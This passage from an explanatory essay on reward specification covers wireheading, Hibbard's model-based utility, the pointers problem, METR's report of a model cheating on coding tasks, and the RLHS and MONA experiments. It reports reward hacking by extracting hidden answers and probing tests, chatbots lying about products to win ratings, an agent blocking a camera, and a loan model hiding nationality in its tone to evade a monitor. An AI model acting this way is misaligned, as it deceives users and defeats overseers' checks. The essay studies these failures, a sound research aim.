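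Ring and Orseau call these results statements and support them with arguments less rigorous than proofs. They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive, because it controls the box and can lose reward only if something changes its code.

These agents don't misunderstand their objectives. Their designers wrote objectives about the observable history while caring about the system trajectory.

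### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of observations and actions. It then scores the hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all possible sequences z of hidden states.

The history includes the agent's actions, so if the courier robot covered the lens, the history would include that too. A picture of a parcel would then be no evidence of a delivery, and the probability that the parcel is at the door would stay low.

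Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden switches. They go through a fixed cycle of seven settings, except that at each step one switch has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong position. The agent observes two of the switches and can replace its observations with anything. It scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. If it gives one position of that switch a probability of p, its expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it gains by being well informed. If it replaced its observations, it would lose track of the cycle, since the chance that no error has occurred falls to about 37 percent after 100 steps. Hibbard proves that this agent does not replace its observations.

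Hibbard offers no general proof, and the result depends on the example. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned the correct model no longer needs to observe the world, so it loses nothing by deceiving itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a utility function over states does not guarantee against self-delusion, because some such functions directly favour it. This could happen with the courier. The image on the camera's sensor is itself a state of the world, so a designer who scores that state has written the first objective in the table again. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that the functions in his 2011 paper are different in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

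A larger difficulty is that the designer has to write the objective before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes describing the relevant things in advance, in text or pictures for instance, and having the agent look for matching structures in its model. An objective might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent first learns about the world under a separate training objective, then switches to the real one when its model is good enough. If nothing in the model matches "John Smith" or "healthy", the agent fails or keeps searching. If several things match, the objective is ambiguous. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in the model also become errors in the utility.

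### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why the matching may fail even if the agent's model is excellent. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, which a person infers and doesn't observe directly. People's values are therefore stated in terms of their own models of the world, and parts of those models may be wrong.

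Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether the wish is fulfilled. An agent that plans with the person's model would make bad predictions. If it plans with its own better model, the utility function lacks one of its inputs, because that model contains no ghosts. Jeffrey's theory, which Demski prefers, can represent the wish as a preference about a proposition, but that doesn't determine what another agent should do about it.

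Most human concepts, unlike ghosts, correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that an alien with a very different model could still recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because studying one tree helps to predict others. But even when a matching pattern exists, the designer may not be able to direct the agent to it.

Having people rank pictures of possible worlds may not avoid the problem, because the AI can learn their estimates of how good each world is, and those estimates depend on the information they get. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from a world where a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person will probably rank that world low only if the pictures include news of mass graves, so the AI may learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

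People could instead rank the AI's possible actions, but they would have to predict the consequences, which they may lack the time or knowledge to do. Some actions may involve concepts they don't have, as genetic engineering would have for a premodern thinker. Watching what people do can also miss things they care about, such as the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

### A score and the outcome it stands for

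Designers usually settle for a score that can be calculated, and an agent can raise that score without producing the outcome. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it used a set of software tasks to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

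METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

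| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The figures show how much a result can depend on what the judge counts as success, but they don't measure how much worse the model's work was than its score.

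### When the judge looks

A judge may assess an action differently once its consequences are known. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) studies this effect in long tasks. Judges scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs, first with only the events up to each action and then with more of what followed. Seeing the immediate result moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking.

In one run, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, then took it out, opened the microwave, heated the mug and put it back. Given only the immediate results, one judge scored the early mistake 0.90 and opening the microwave 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the judge was also given the heating step, and to 0.76 when it was given the whole run.

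Later information doesn't always improve a judgement about the decision. Suppose one courier robot reads the board at the quay and takes the fast ferry, while another boards without looking and happens to get the fast one too. A judge who sees only the 20-minute crossings gives both the same score. Over many trips the second robot's slow crossings will lower its average, so this mostly adds noise. But the score also leaves out what each robot expected. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) calls this a blind spot in current training methods, which calculate the learning signal entirely from what follows an action. The paper represents the agent's expectation separately, as success, failure or uncertainty.

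The more serious difficulty is that the agent may influence the judge. Two experiments from January 2025 deal with this, one by moving the judgement later and the other by moving it earlier.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. People usually give these ratings straight after a conversation, so the ratings depend on what they expect to happen next. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this teaches a model to raise expectations instead of giving good advice.

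Their main setting is an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product is worth 1.

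Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that one does, the customer buys that one, expecting about 1, and gets −1. The lie therefore gets better feedback than the truth at the end of the conversation, but worse feedback after the television arrives. In a published example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while one trained with hindsight said that none did.

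Letting real customers suffer the consequences during training would be slow and unfair, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A larger language model played the customer, made the purchase, was told whether the product met the requirement and then compared two versions of the service. They collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task. What happens after the simulated purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misdescribing it.

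They then tested the trained chatbots on simulated customers and, in a separate study, on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
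| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were almost equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When the small model under training also simulated the consequences, true utility in tests with simulated customers was still 0.12.

The judge also has to wait long enough. With a discount factor γ, stopping after N steps can change the comparison of two policies by at most

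γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0 and about 0.05 for N = 50. It is useful only if later consequences really matter less. Hindsight also leaves out the options that people passed up. In the human study, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable product they had missed.

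### Approval in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite concern, that an agent learning from results may discover a multi-step plan that earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits the reward each action can earn.

An ordinary learning agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. A MONA agent maximises only

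immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough.
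- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow does so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality.
- **Moving boxes.** An agent on a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, and the agent is supposed to push only one.

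In the third setting, the agent can use a box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. The intended solution would earn 0.9 if it took 10 steps, and this one would earn 1.8 if it took 20. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore blocks the camera. The MONA agent doesn't, because blocking the camera earns nothing at that step and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

The coding model trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on thorough tests the researchers had kept back. In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model made better decisions than is possible without nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had encoded nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The MONA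 model's decisions were about as good as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect them. In both settings, the two models received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

Some details make the experiments less realistic. The researchers told the coding model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, but the loan model still hid the information, so the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding.

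### Why the two remedies conflict

Liang and colleagues base the reward on consequences because a judge who can't see them rewards whatever looks good. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consequences from the reward, since a judge who sees them rewards any way of producing them, including tampering with the judge. Each method leaves the other's problem unsolved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, and that their method doesn't prevent flattery. They also show how hindsight can fail. When they based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

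They list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent finishes the task.
3. The overseer consults a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in the world, and uses the result.
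5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS comes closest to letting the overseer finish the task in a simulator, because a simulated customer decides what to buy and then learns the result. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the published contrast between the two kinds of training in the box-moving task. It also adds several methods of learning the approval, as a first step towards comparing such constructions by experiment.

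The safer methods can reduce performance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and intend it for future systems whose plans people can't understand.

The choice between judging in hindsight and approving in advance depends on what the agent can influence. A shop's chatbot can't change a television's resolution but can easily mislead customers about it, so judging in hindsight is the better protection. An agent that writes its own tests or can reach the camera is safer with approval in advance. Judging in hindsight works best when the agent can't affect the result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a forecaster on events that have already been resolved, while withholding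 everything that became known after each forecast's date. The rating agency's problem can't arise in such training, because no forecast can change an event that is over, but it can return once people act on the trained system's forecasts.

### Whatever people eventually approve of

Telling an agent to bring about whatever people eventually approve of would let them judge the real outcome, with time to think and to correct early mistakes, but the instruction doesn't specify a date. Suppose the agent is choosing between a road and a railway, and can predict the share of residents who will approve of each.

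| Project | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years and from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 35% | 65% | 40% |
| Railway | 25% | 50% | 70% |

The road wins after one year and after ten, and the railway wins after thirty. Both projects succeed if "eventually" means that a majority approves at some time, but only the railway succeeds if it means that a majority approves from some time on. No poll can confirm success in the second sense. In the first sense, an agent with an unpopular project can always expect approval later, as with the button that can always be pressed later.

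The instruction also doesn't specify whose approval counts. Suppose 40 of 100 residents like the road and 60 hate it. If 40 of the people who hate it move away, approval among the remaining residents rises to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. An agent that counts only the remaining residents therefore has a reason to drive out people who hate the road. It could also advertise, hide the accident figures or make people dependent on the road. All these plans succeed by the standard the agent was given, because the people judging the road are part of the future that the agent is shaping.

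A designer can name a date and a fixed group of judges, including those who leave. This removes the ambiguity, and the agent no longer gains by driving people out, but it can still try to change the judges' opinions until that date. Asking for their approval today prevents that, but leaves out whatever they would have learned by living with the road. The objective could instead be what the judges would approve of if they knew all the consequences and the agent had not influenced them. This includes what they would have learned, but nobody can observe that approval, so the agent would have to estimate it from a model of the judges. The designer would also have to say which influences are legitimate, since telling people the accident figures also changes their minds.
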